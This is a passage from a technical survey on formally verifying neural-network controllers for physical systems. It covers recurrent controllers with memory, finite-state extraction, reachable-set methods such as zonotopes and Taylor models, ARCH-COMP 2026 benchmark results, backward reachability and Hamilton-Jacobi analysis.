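This approach can cover the physical camera if the images come from it. However, the result is a probability estimated from data, and the estimate can be wrong in two ways.

The first is a shortage of test images, since the table gives zero probability to any dangerous estimate that does not appear in them. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by replacing each probability with a confidence interval, which produces an interval Markov decision process like those in the previous section.

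Second, the chain draws a new estimate at every step, independently of earlier errors in the same state. Suppose one estimate in ten is wrong and three wrong estimates in a row cause an accident. If errors are independent, the chance of an accident over any three given steps is one in a thousand. But if glare causes the error and lasts for all three steps, the chance can be as high as one in ten. More images of the same kind do not fix this. The builder needs recorded sequences or a separate condition for glare.

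### Signs that the observation model is failing

A cell deserves attention if images of its states lead to opposite actions. In the running example, with a sensor error of 0.5, states in the cell [0, 1] give readings between −0.5 and 1.5, so the controller may push in either direction. This is harmless in that cell because the state is far from the edge.

Disagreement between the controller's actions within a cell is more worrying in front of an obstacle. Suppose a vehicle steers left from one side of a cell and right from the other. The interval of possible steering angles then includes straight ahead, so the model contains a transition into the obstacle. Smaller cells remove this transition from most positions, but perhaps not all. If the image and the network's output change smoothly with position, the vehicle steers straight ahead at some point between the two sides. The builder should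 simulate from that point before dismissing the counterexample as spurious. If the actions still disagree when the cell shrinks to a single state, the cause is a variable other than position, such as the height of the sun, and the builder should split that variable's range instead.

During operation, fog, a dirty lens or an obstacle missing from the map can produce readings that the model does not contain. In the running example, where the error is at most 0.5, a reading of 2.7 is impossible while the state is in [−2, 2], so a monitor can raise an alarm. A reading of 0 when the state is 2 looks normal because other states can produce it, but the controller then does nothing and the state moves to 2.4, outside the interval.

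Comparing successive readings catches more faults. After a reading of 2, the state must lie in [1.5, 2] and the action is −1.6, so the next reading must lie between −0.3 and 1.3. A sensor stuck at 2 would give itself away at the next step. (Controllers that themselves use past readings are the subject of the next section.)

The system also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. Manganaris and colleagues describe monitors that halt the controller so that a person can intervene. Halting may be enough for a robot arm, but in the running example the state grows by a fifth at every step while the controller is off.

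## Controllers with memory: which internal states can occur

Many controllers also use past readings, for example to estimate a velocity that a single camera image does not show. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, from one step to the next:

h_t = δ(h_{t−1}, y_t),  u_t = π(h_t).

The update δ combines the old hidden vector with the new reading, and π chooses the action. The same reading can therefore lead to different actions, depending on what came before it.

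The state of the closed loop is now the pair (x, h) of plant state and hidden vector, and a grid over both quickly becomes too large. If the hidden vector has 32 numbers, dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 10³² cells, even before dividing the plant's state. Most of those cells contain only hidden vectors that never occur.

### A false alarm from impossible memories

Suppose the sensor in the running example reports the starting state and then fails. The network stores a positive start in neuron p and the size of a negative start in neuron n, because a ReLU neuron cannot hold a negative number. At each step it acts on this memory and then shrinks it to match the expected motion:

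u = −0.8p + 0.8n,  p⁺ = 0.4p,  n⁺ = 0.4n.

The stored value p − n always equals x, so the loop is still x⁺ = 0.4x, which is safe. But a verifier that bounds each quantity separately derives only that p and n each lie in [0, 2]. The table shows three corners of the box [0, 2] × [0, 2] when the state is 2.

| Memory (p, n) | Can it occur? | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | yes | −1.6 | 0.8 |
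| (2, 2) | never | 0 | 2.4 |
| (0, 2) | only when x = −2 | 1.6 | 4 |

The last two rows are false alarms. No starting state produces (2, 2), because one of the two neurons is always zero. The memory (0, 2) does occur, but on the other side of the range, where its action is correct. So whether a hidden vector can occur depends on the combination of its entries and on the state of the plant.

### Replacing the memory with a finite one

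One way to avoid these combinations is to give the controller a memory with finitely many states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, do this with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each of the B units in that layer can output only −1, 0 or 1, so at most 3^B memory states are possible. The method has five steps:

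1. Run the trained controller and record its hidden vectors.
2. Train the autoencoder to reproduce them.
3. Insert the autoencoder into the connection that carries the hidden vector from step to step. If performance drops, retrain the result to match the original network's action probabilities.
4. Run the modified controller and tabulate which memory state follows each memory state and reading, and which action the controller takes.
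5. Merge memory states that behave identically.

A second autoencoder reduces camera images to finitely many symbols in the same way. Koul and colleagues tested the method on controllers for six Atari video games, with four sizes of autoencoder for each. The table covers every game except Freeway, where the controller always moves up and needs only one memory state.

| Game | Original score | Score with finite memory | Memory states after merging |
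|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 to 4 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 to 33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97 to 100 | 13 to 14 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040 to 1,430 | 6 to 12 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377 to 423 | 8 to 11 |

The number of memory states that occur can be far below 3^B. The smaller Pong autoencoders had 64 units, which allow about 3 × 10³⁰ states, but fewer than 400 occurred. Merging also showed that each image symbol leads to the same action whatever came before, so the Pong controller needs no memory.

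In Breakout, the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first board. The modified controller failed to press it and ran out of time. Koul and colleagues attribute the lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders to rare situations in which the autoencoder reproduced the hidden vector badly. This weakness is worrying for safety work because rare situations are often the dangerous ones.

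### Checking the extracted controller

The resulting table is a finite-state controller, which consists of a set of memory states, a rule for choosing actions and a rule for updating the memory. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) extracts such controllers and verifies them on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a finite probabilistic model in which the controller receives an observation instead of the state. The controller and model together form a finite Markov chain whose states pair a model state with a memory state (*Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, 2026). Ordinary model checking then computes the chance of success.

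In a small example by Carr and colleagues, three states look the same to the controller, which must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. A controller with two memory states can alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

If the check fails, the program examines the controller's choices in the critical states. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training there, while definite but wrong ones suggest that the controller needs more memory.

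The largest test had 160,000 model states and required a robot to reach a target while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. A controller with nine memory states succeeded with a probability of 0.98, after about 2.3 hours of computation. PRISM-POMDP, a conventional planner, ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2 per cent of optimal, but their table shows larger gaps. In one maze, their controller's expected cost was 13.29, about 10 per cent higher than the 12.04 achieved by another planner.

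Newer methods choose the number of memory states more directly. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) compares two that need only recorded observations and actions. One is automata learning with the Alergia algorithm, which arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose later actions do not differ significantly. The other trains a second network to imitate the original network using a fixed number of memory states, which therefore does not grow exponentially with the width of a layer. The program then queries this second network for every combination of memory state and observation. A table built only from recorded runs would have no entry for combinations that never came up.

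The next table compares the original networks with the extracted controllers. The networks' values come from 512 simulated runs, and the extracted controllers' values come from a model checker. Values are rewards for the first two tasks and probabilities of success for the others, so higher is better throughout.

| Task | Model states | Original network | Automata learning | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
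| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The imitating networks needed only three memory states. The gap between them and the original networks was wider when a single controller had to work across a whole family of models, and in one such task it grew as the original network improved. The same imitating network with a continuous memory matched the original, so Hudák and colleagues conclude that the limit on memory caused the gap.

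These proofs cover the extracted controller, so an engineer relying on a proof must deploy that controller instead of the network. A small change to the memory can change the outcome. Suppose the two-neuron controller can store only multiples of 0.5. It then stores a starting state of 0.2 as zero and never acts, so the state leaves [−2, 2] after 13 steps. In the earlier example with an input quantiser, rounding was harmless because a new reading corrected the error at each step, but here the controller receives no further readings.

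A builder can also combine extraction with a grid for a continuous plant. The model then pairs each cell with each memory state, and forward search finds the pairs that can occur. With three memory states, the maze vehicle's 91,035 cells would give at most 273,105 pairs. The builder would also need to quantise the sensor readings into symbols and allow for every symbol the sensor could produce in each cell.

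### Bounding the memory of the original network

If the network cannot be changed, the verifier can compute a set that contains its hidden vectors at each step. The simplest way is to propagate an interval for each quantity. For the two-neuron controller and starts in [0, 2], n remains zero, and the bounds on x change as follows.

| Step | Bound on p | Bound on x | Real states |
|---|---|---|---|
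| 0 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| 1 | [0, 0.8] | [−1.6, 2.4] | [0, 0.8] |
| 2 | [0, 0.32] | [−2.56, 2.88] | [0, 0.32] |
| 3 | [0, 0.128] | [−3.33, 3.46] | [0, 0.128] |

The real states shrink, but the bound keeps widening because the verifier no longer keeps track of the fact that p equals x. Smaller starting cells only delay this, since the width of the bound still grows by about a fifth per step.

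The interval computed for an internal state sometimes widens because the state really can take more values. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that adds up its readings. If the readings are 1 and 2, with errors of up to 1 each, the total lies in [0, 2] after the first step and in [1, 5] after the second. If the errors are independent, every value in those intervals can occur. In a closed loop, however, each action affects the next reading, so treating the readings as independent adds totals that cannot occur.

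Unrolling keeps track of these links. It replaces T steps of the loop with one large network containing T copies of the loop, and the verifier bounds this network in a single pass. In the example, linear bounds over three copies would give 0.4³x = 0.064x, which is exact. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice between one long pass and T short ones as a trade-off between computational cost and tightness. Unrolling also proves safety for only T steps.

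An invariant can cover unlimited time. For the two-neuron controller, the condition x = p − n holds at the start. If it holds at one step, it also holds at the next:

x⁺ = 1.2(p − n) − 0.8(p − n) = 0.4(p − n) = p⁺ − n⁺.

With this condition, every x in [−2, 2] moves to a state in [−0.8, 0.8], so the loop is safe forever. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) search automatically for invariants of the hidden vector, which turns a problem about a recurrent network into queries about non-recurrent ones. They report that their prototype performed orders of magnitude better than earlier methods. Marzari and Marchesini object that precise invariants are hard to find for nonlinear networks and that the results are often too conservative.

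Zhang and Xu (*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2026) compute exact reachable sets for ReLU networks without unrolling them. Each set includes both the starting state and the current state, and they match the hidden vectors of successive steps so that both come from the same start. Each unstable neuron adds a binary variable at every step, as in mixed-integer optimisation, so ten unstable neurons add 50 binary variables over five steps.

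To limit this growth, the user sets a maximum number of switches. The program keeps switches for the neurons where the linear relaxation described earlier would lose the most precision, and relaxes the rest. It measures this loss as the area between the neuron's graph and the relaxation's upper line, which is −lm/2 for an input in [l, m]. The result is sound for any limit. However, Zhang and Xu use a second recurrent network to model the plant, so the proof needs a bound on that network's error, as with any learned model.

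### Estimating the share of memories that lead to a violation

Marzari and Marchesini fix a state and its observation, and ask what share of the feasible hidden vectors would make the controller choose a forbidden action. This share measures how common violations are, which bounds on the hidden vectors do not show.

They prove that computing such a share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. The proof builds on the construction in *Reluplex*, which turns a formula into a network whose output is positive exactly when the input makes the formula true. Later work showed that measuring the set of such inputs amounts to counting the solutions. For a single step of a recurrent network with a fixed observation, the hidden vector is the only remaining input, so the problem is the same as for an ordinary network. Like the earlier hardness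 results, this does not rule out a proof that a particular controller has no violations.

Their tool, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share by sampling:

1. During training, record which hidden vectors occur in which states of the environment.
2. Use these pairs to train a classifier that predicts whether a given hidden vector can occur in a given state.
3. For the state under test, draw random hidden vectors from the surrounding box and keep those that the classifier accepts.
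4. Run the controller on each accepted vector and count the forbidden actions.

For a sampling error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, the required number of accepted vectors is

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

The stated margin is the sum of this sampling error, the classifier's measured error rate, and the uncertainty in that measurement. If the classifier is wrong in 1 per cent of test cases and the other two terms are 2 percentage points each, the total margin is 5 points. Achieving this with 99.9 per cent confidence requires about 10,400 accepted vectors and the same number of test cases for the classifier. Reducing the sampling error alone to 0.1 points would require about 4.1 million accepted vectors.

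The experiments used robots that navigate a grid and see only the neighbouring squares, and pairs of robots that must push a box together. In the table, "exact solver" means a method based on linear bounds that measures the share of violating vectors among those the classifier accepts. "No classifier" means sampling the whole box of vectors. The margins apply with 99 per cent confidence, and the times exclude training.

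| Task | Hidden numbers | Exact solver | No classifier | RNN-ProVe | Time for RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 0.03 s |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 0.02 s |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | none after 45 min | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 0.02 s |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | not applicable | not tested | 1.73% ± 2.12 | 0.05 s |

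In the first row, the full box makes violations look almost 17 times as common. On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also determine feasibility exactly. The solver's result was then 1.44 per cent, so the classifier had barely affected the result.

The margin for the 16 × 16 grid is less convincing. The classifier was wrong in 1.64 per cent of test cases, but RNN-ProVe calculates its percentage only from the accepted vectors, about an eighth of the million drawn. If the classifier erred as often on the drawn vectors, and always by accepting infeasible ones, about 13 per cent of the accepted vectors would be infeasible, which could shift the result by far more than 2.61 points. The proof avoids this problem by measuring shares of the whole box, but the tool reports a share of the accepted vectors.

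The percentage also doesn't measure how often the controller fails in operation, because RNN-ProVe draws vectors evenly from the box, whereas a running controller may visit some of them constantly and others almost never.

### What each approach lets an engineer claim

| Approach | What the result covers | Strongest claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a finite-state controller | the extracted controller on a finite model | proof of safety, or an exact probability of success | performance lost in extraction |
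| Bound the hidden vectors | the original network with the modelled plant | proof of safety, for unlimited time with an invariant | bounds that widen, or too many switches |
| Sample with a classifier | the original network in chosen states | an estimated share of violations | coverage and accuracy of the classifier |

An engineer who can replace the network should try extraction first, because the check then applies to the controller that will run. If the network must stay, only bounds on its hidden vectors can support a claim that it never fails. Sampling is better for finding weak spots before attempting a proof. On the 8 × 8 grid, for instance, RNN-ProVe mapped the squares where past readings were most likely to lead the robot into an obstacle.

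RNN-ProVe handles only discrete states, observations and actions. Marzari and Marchesini leave continuous spaces to future work, and suggest either quantising them into a finite abstraction or over-approximating the feasible hidden vectors with reachable sets.

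## Computing reachable sets without a grid

Even a grid built lazily needs cells everywhere the closed loop can go, and their number rises steeply with the number of coordinates. The main alternative encloses the set of initial states in a simple shape and pushes that shape through the network and the plant one control step at a time. Each new shape must contain every state the real system can be in at that time. If no shape touches the unsafe set, the loop is safe up to the last step computed, provided the shapes also cover the motion between steps. Polar, Verisig 2.0 and BBReach all work this way.

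### Five kinds of set

The true set of reachable states rarely has a simple shape, so a tool has to enclose it in a simpler one. How much unreachable space the enclosure adds depends on the kind of shape used. In the formulas below, s is a list of symbols s₁ to s_p, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1.

| Set | Formula | What it represents exactly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | a ≤ x ≤ b | independent ranges | very low, but every link between coordinates is lost |
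| Zonotope | c + Gs | any linear image of a box | G gains columns with every approximation |
| Polynomial zonotope | c + Σ_j g_j · s₁^{e₁ⱼ} ⋯ s_p^{e_pⱼ} | curved images of a box | terms multiply, and exact ranges are hard to find |
| Star set | c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d | any bounded convex set with flat faces | one linear program for every bound |
| Taylor model | p(s) + I, with p a polynomial and I a box of errors | polynomial functions of the starting state | the number of terms rises steeply with the degree |

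Boxes give loose bounds when the plant mixes coordinates. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, and the initial states form an upright square. After one step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) describes the same effect when one program bounds the network, another bounds the plant, and the two exchange only ranges.

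Rotating a zonotope doesn't change its size, because the program only multiplies its centre c and generator matrix G by the rotation matrix. A zonotope can also represent two quantities that depend on the same unknown, by using the same symbol in both. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses this to avoid errors like the one interval arithmetic makes with x − x, where it treats the two occurrences of x as independent and so doesn't return 0.

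Polynomial zonotopes add products and powers of symbols, so they can represent the curve (s₁, s₁²) exactly, whereas a zonotope has to enclose it in a much larger area. Star sets are always convex but can be cut by any hyperplane. The triangle used in the linear relaxation of an unstable neuron is a star set, but a zonotope can only cover it with a larger parallelogram. Splitting a star set at each unstable neuron's kink gives an exact result, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially, as with the exact solvers described earlier.

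Taylor models store a polynomial in the starting state together with a bound on its error. With 12 symbolic variables, a polynomial of degree 3 has up to 455 terms per coordinate, and one of degree 5 has up to 6,188. Tools therefore keep the degree low and include the remaining terms in the error bound.

### One control step in detail

A pendulum from the benchmarks discussed below shows how a tool combines a Taylor model with linear bounds on the network. Its angle θ and angular velocity ω obey

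θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where the network chooses the torque T every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. The pendulum starts with θ in [1, 1.175] and ω in [0, 0.2].

1. Write the starting states with one symbol each: θ₀ = 1.0875 + 0.0875s₁ and ω₀ = 0.1 + 0.1s₂.
2. Bound the network over this set with linear relaxation. If the upper and lower bounds have the same slopes, the result has the form T = aθ₀ + bω₀ + c, plus an error of at most e.
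3. Guess a box that contains the motion during the whole period, and check that the equations cannot carry the state out of it. If the check fails, enlarge the box.
4. Expand the motion in powers of time: θ(t) = θ₀ + ω₀t + (2 sin θ₀ + 8T)t²/2 + R. Replace T by its formula from step 2 and sin θ₀ by a polynomial in s₁ with its own error bound. The box from step 3 limits the remainder R. Treat ω in the same way.
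5. Check the safety property for every t between 0 and 0.05. Then set t = 0.05 to obtain the starting set of the next step.

The substitution in step 4 preserves the link between state and action, since both are now functions of s₁ and s₂. If ω stays within [−1, 1], the remainder R is at most about 0.00004, whereas a network error of e = 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the angle and 0.004 to the angular velocity. In this example, tighter bounds on the network would therefore help more than a more accurate treatment of the plant.

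Some tools accept only certain kinds of network. The first version of Verisig turns each neuron into a differential equation, which works for the smooth sigmoid function σ because σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Zhang and colleagues note that this method can't handle ReLU networks. Other tools, such as ReachNN, can handle both sigmoid and ReLU networks because they fit a polynomial to the whole network and bound the approximation error.

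### How errors grow from step to step

The running example, started from [1, 2], shows the effect of not tracking how u depends on x. The second column bounds 1.2x and the network's two neurons separately at each step. The third uses a single symbol s throughout, starting from x₀ = 1.5 + 0.5s.

| Step | Separate intervals | Shared symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [−0.4, 1.6] | [0.4, 0.8] |
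| 2 | [−1.76, 2.24] | [0.16, 0.32] |
| 3 | [−3.90, 4.10] | [0.064, 0.128] |

With the shared symbol, the action is u = −1.2 − 0.4s and the exact next state is 0.6 + 0.2s. With separate intervals, the width doubles at every step, and the second interval already leaves the safe set. Cutting the starting set into smaller pieces only delays the exit, and each additional step of delay requires twice as many pieces.

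Yet a grid of four cells proved this system safe for all time using the same crude intervals. With the grid, the first step also gives [−0.4, 1.6]. The model then marks the three cells that this interval touches and bounds the successors of each one separately. Each cell has width 1, so the bound on its successors again has width 2 rather than 4. The grid covers the set afresh at every step, so the error of one step does not feed into the next. A tool without a grid could also split its set at every step, but it would have to merge pieces to limit their number, as BBReach does.

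Shared symbols do not remove all errors. From [−1, 2], both neurons in the running example are unstable, and a zonotope has to enclose each kink with a new symbol. Starting from x = 0.5 + 1.5s, the usual construction gives

x⁺ = 0.2 + 0.6s − 0.27s′ + 0.27s″,

where s′ and s″ stand for the two approximation errors. The range is [−0.93, 1.33], while the real successors fill [−0.4, 0.8]. Every later step that crosses zero adds two more symbols. Trapiello and colleagues limit the total by replacing the least important symbols with a new independent one, chosen so that the new set still contains the old one. This caps the computation per step but discards some of the links.

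A proof for a limited number of steps can sometimes prove safety for all time. From [−2, 2], one zonotope step gives [−1.6, 1.6]. This lies inside the starting set, so [−2, 2] is invariant and the loop is safe forever, without dividing the state space into cells. The argument works only if a step maps the starting set into itself, which is much harder to show when the set is large and the network has hundreds of unstable neurons.

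Zhang and colleagues avoid step-by-step errors by treating the state after t steps as one function of the starting state. Their tool, DeepNNC, runs the closed loop from selected starting states and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the values in between. If two starts a and b lead to values φ(a) and φ(b), no start between them leads to a value below

(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

For one step of the running example from [1, 2], L is 0.4 and the bound is also 0.4, which is exact. If the gap between the bound and the lowest value found is too large, the program adds another start. Zhang and colleagues report average speed-ups of 37 to 768 times over three other tools. But the guarantee requires a valid L, and the constant they derive from the equations grows exponentially with time. DeepNNC instead estimates local constants, so an underestimate could produce a false proof. It also nests its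 searches over the coordinates, which becomes slow when many of them are uncertain.

### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verification tools. Its category for plants controlled by neural networks is the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's results for four tools on twelve benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear network bounds with Taylor models, as in the pendulum example. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and immrax uses intervals or sets with flat faces.

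The table gives the seconds each tool needed for a proof. A dash means that the report lists no result. (The next section covers the collision avoidance benchmark.)

| Task | Coordinates | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in a box | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
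| Cart with rotating weight, reach a goal (sigmoid network) | 4 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Simple car, reach a goal | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violated |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
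| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not proved | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller start | unknown | – | – |

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found real violations on two further tasks, an airplane and a double pendulum with a second controller. The immrax results are for a different system, because immrax assumes that the network acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This explains the disagreement on the single pendulum, which fails its specification under continuous control but meets it when the network acts every 0.05 seconds. For the attitude task, the report's table marks the immrax result as a violation, but the text describes a successful proof.

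Proofs in a few seconds for six coordinates are well beyond a fine grid, but most of the starting sets are small. In the attitude task, every coordinate starts in an interval 0.01 wide. Covering a region one unit wide in all six coordinates with starting sets of that size would take a trillion runs. The simple car starts within 0.05 of a known position and 0.01 of a known speed and heading. The quadrotor's starting set is wider, at 0.8 in each of three positions and three velocities, but its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. The horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds, and the networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons.

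The cart-pole task has the most control steps, because its network acts 50 times a second for ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each starting interval to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves under 3 per cent of the starting set's volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency loosens the bounds.

In the docking task, the spacecraft must approach within a speed limit that depends on its distance. The simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set explodes over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved boundary of the speed limit. The starting set also leaves almost no margin, since at its fastest and closest corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach did prove the property after the range of starting velocities was halved.

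The two navigation controllers steer the same robot around an obstacle, but one network, the robust one, was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the robust network safe in 2.3 seconds without splitting the starting set, and took 412 seconds for the standard network. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 25 pieces for the robust network and 640 for the standard one. JuliaReach verified only the robust network. An engineer who can retrain the network may therefore gain more from doing so than from changing tools.

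Progress from year to year has been modest. The benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the tools proved essentially the same properties. JuliaReach showed the clearest improvement, cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Splitting the starting set

Most of the harder proofs above relied on cutting the starting set into pieces and analysing each one separately. Smaller pieces, like smaller cells, leave fewer neurons unstable, and the plant's equations are closer to linear over each piece. The pieces can be analysed in parallel, but their number multiplies with each coordinate that is cut. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces by cutting three coordinates into eight parts each and a fourth into two. Cutting all six uncertain coordinates into eight would have produced 262,144.

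Trapiello and colleagues use the symbols to decide where to cut. In the zonotope above, x⁺ = 0.2 + 0.6s − 0.27s′ + 0.27s″, the uncertain start contributes 0.6 to the half-width of the range and the approximation errors contribute 0.53. Errors this large suggest that a cut will help, and a cut at x = 0 removes them completely because it makes both neurons stable in each half. If the errors contributed only 0.01, almost all of the range would be reachable and cutting would gain nothing. When there are several coordinates, the program cuts the one whose symbol has the most influence on the result.

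### Working backwards from the target

A tool can also work backward from the unsafe set or the goal to find the states that lead there. Disturbances make "lead there" ambiguous, because one state may have several successors. To verify safety, the tool must find the states that enter the unsafe set under at least one disturbance, while to verify that the controller reaches a goal, it must find those that enter the goal under every disturbance.

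Suppose the running example has a disturbance d of at most 0.05 in magnitude, so that x⁺ = 0.4x + d, and the goal is [−0.1, 0.1]. Every state in the must-set, [−0.125, 0.125], reaches the goal in one step whatever the disturbance, and every state in the may-set, [−0.375, 0.375], reaches it for at least one disturbance. A tool can safely overestimate the may-set of an unsafe region or underestimate the must-set of a goal, but the reverse errors would make its proofs unsound.

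*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes both kinds of set for nonlinear plants with ReLU networks. To enclose a may-set, it uses a mixed-integer optimiser to find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among states whose successors lie in the target. The first box is loose because the optimiser must allow for the entire operating region. The program therefore repeats the calculation inside each new box until the box stops shrinking much. In the attitude task, repeating the calculation made the box about 200 times smaller.

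For a must-set, the program proposes a box inside the enclosure and uses forward analysis to check that all the box's successors lie in the goal. The most reliable way to propose a box was to sample states, keep those that reach the goal, and fit the largest box into the region they span. The samples affect only which box the program proposes, and a poorly chosen box fails the check.

FABRIC then divides the time limit between forward and backward steps. It proves safety if the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last of them also avoids every state from which the system may become unsafe in the remaining steps. It proves that the system reaches a goal if the last forward set lies inside the must-set. In the undisturbed running example, two forward steps take [1, 2] to [0.16, 0.32], and two backward steps from the goal give [−0.625, 0.625]. The first interval lies inside the second,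 so every starting state reaches the goal after four steps.

Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so at least three quarters of the steps in the experiments ran forwards. The table gives times in seconds for the medium-sized networks. Forward analysis proves both properties in one run, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Task | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
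|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Simple car | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

For both properties together, FABRIC was about twice as fast as a precise mixed-integer method on the car but took nearly twice as long on the attitude task. The mixed-integer method is itself far slower than propagating zonotopes or Taylor models. In ARCH-COMP, CORA took about five seconds for the attitude task. The two experiments used different networks and models of time, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to prefer FABRIC where a faster method already succeeds.

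### Controllers that act very often

Control engineers usually prefer controllers that act often, because they can correct errors sooner, but each action adds another approximation of the network and so makes verification harder. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured this effect on the taxiing aircraft, with a generative network in place of the camera. They divided position and heading into 16,384 cells, used CORA to compute each cell's successors, and counted the cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway.

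| Actions per second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

The figure in the last column comes from a different method. For each cell, the program fits a linear formula to the network's action and adds an error margin. CORA then treats the controller as part of the plant's equations, so the number of actions no longer matters. The formula has to hold everywhere the aircraft can travel during the step, so the program fits it over a region larger than the cell, checks that the computed motion stays inside, and enlarges the region if it does not.

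The 84 per cent is a promising estimate rather than a proof. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm the error margins with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but the tools returned no result for about 80 per cent of the cells, even with time limits of up to 12 hours. In a few other cells, the network exceeded the margin by about 5 per cent. Widening all the margins by 10 per cent lowered the estimate to 83 per cent, but most cells were still unconfirmed.

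### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

Instead of storing the shape of a set, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis calculates how close the system can come to failure from each state. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. With no steps left, the value of a state is V₀(x) = l(x). With k steps left, it is

V_k(x) = min{ l(x), min over d of V_{k−1}(x⁺) },

where d ranges over the allowed disturbances. The system can be forced into the unsafe set within k steps exactly when V_k(x) ≤ 0. For a plant that moves continuously, the same rule becomes a partial differential equation.

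In the running example with disturbances of up to 0.4, l(x) is the distance to the nearer end of [−2, 2]. The value at x = 0 is 2 with no steps left, 1.6 with one and 1.44 with two, and it approaches 1.33 as the number of steps grows. So a state that starts at zero always stays at least 1.33 from either end, however long the disturbance lasts.

For most systems V has no simple formula, so the program stores it on its own grid. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) used about 100 points per coordinate. Three coordinates therefore need about a million points, and the computation for the taxiing aircraft took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. Twelve coordinates would need about 10²⁴ points.

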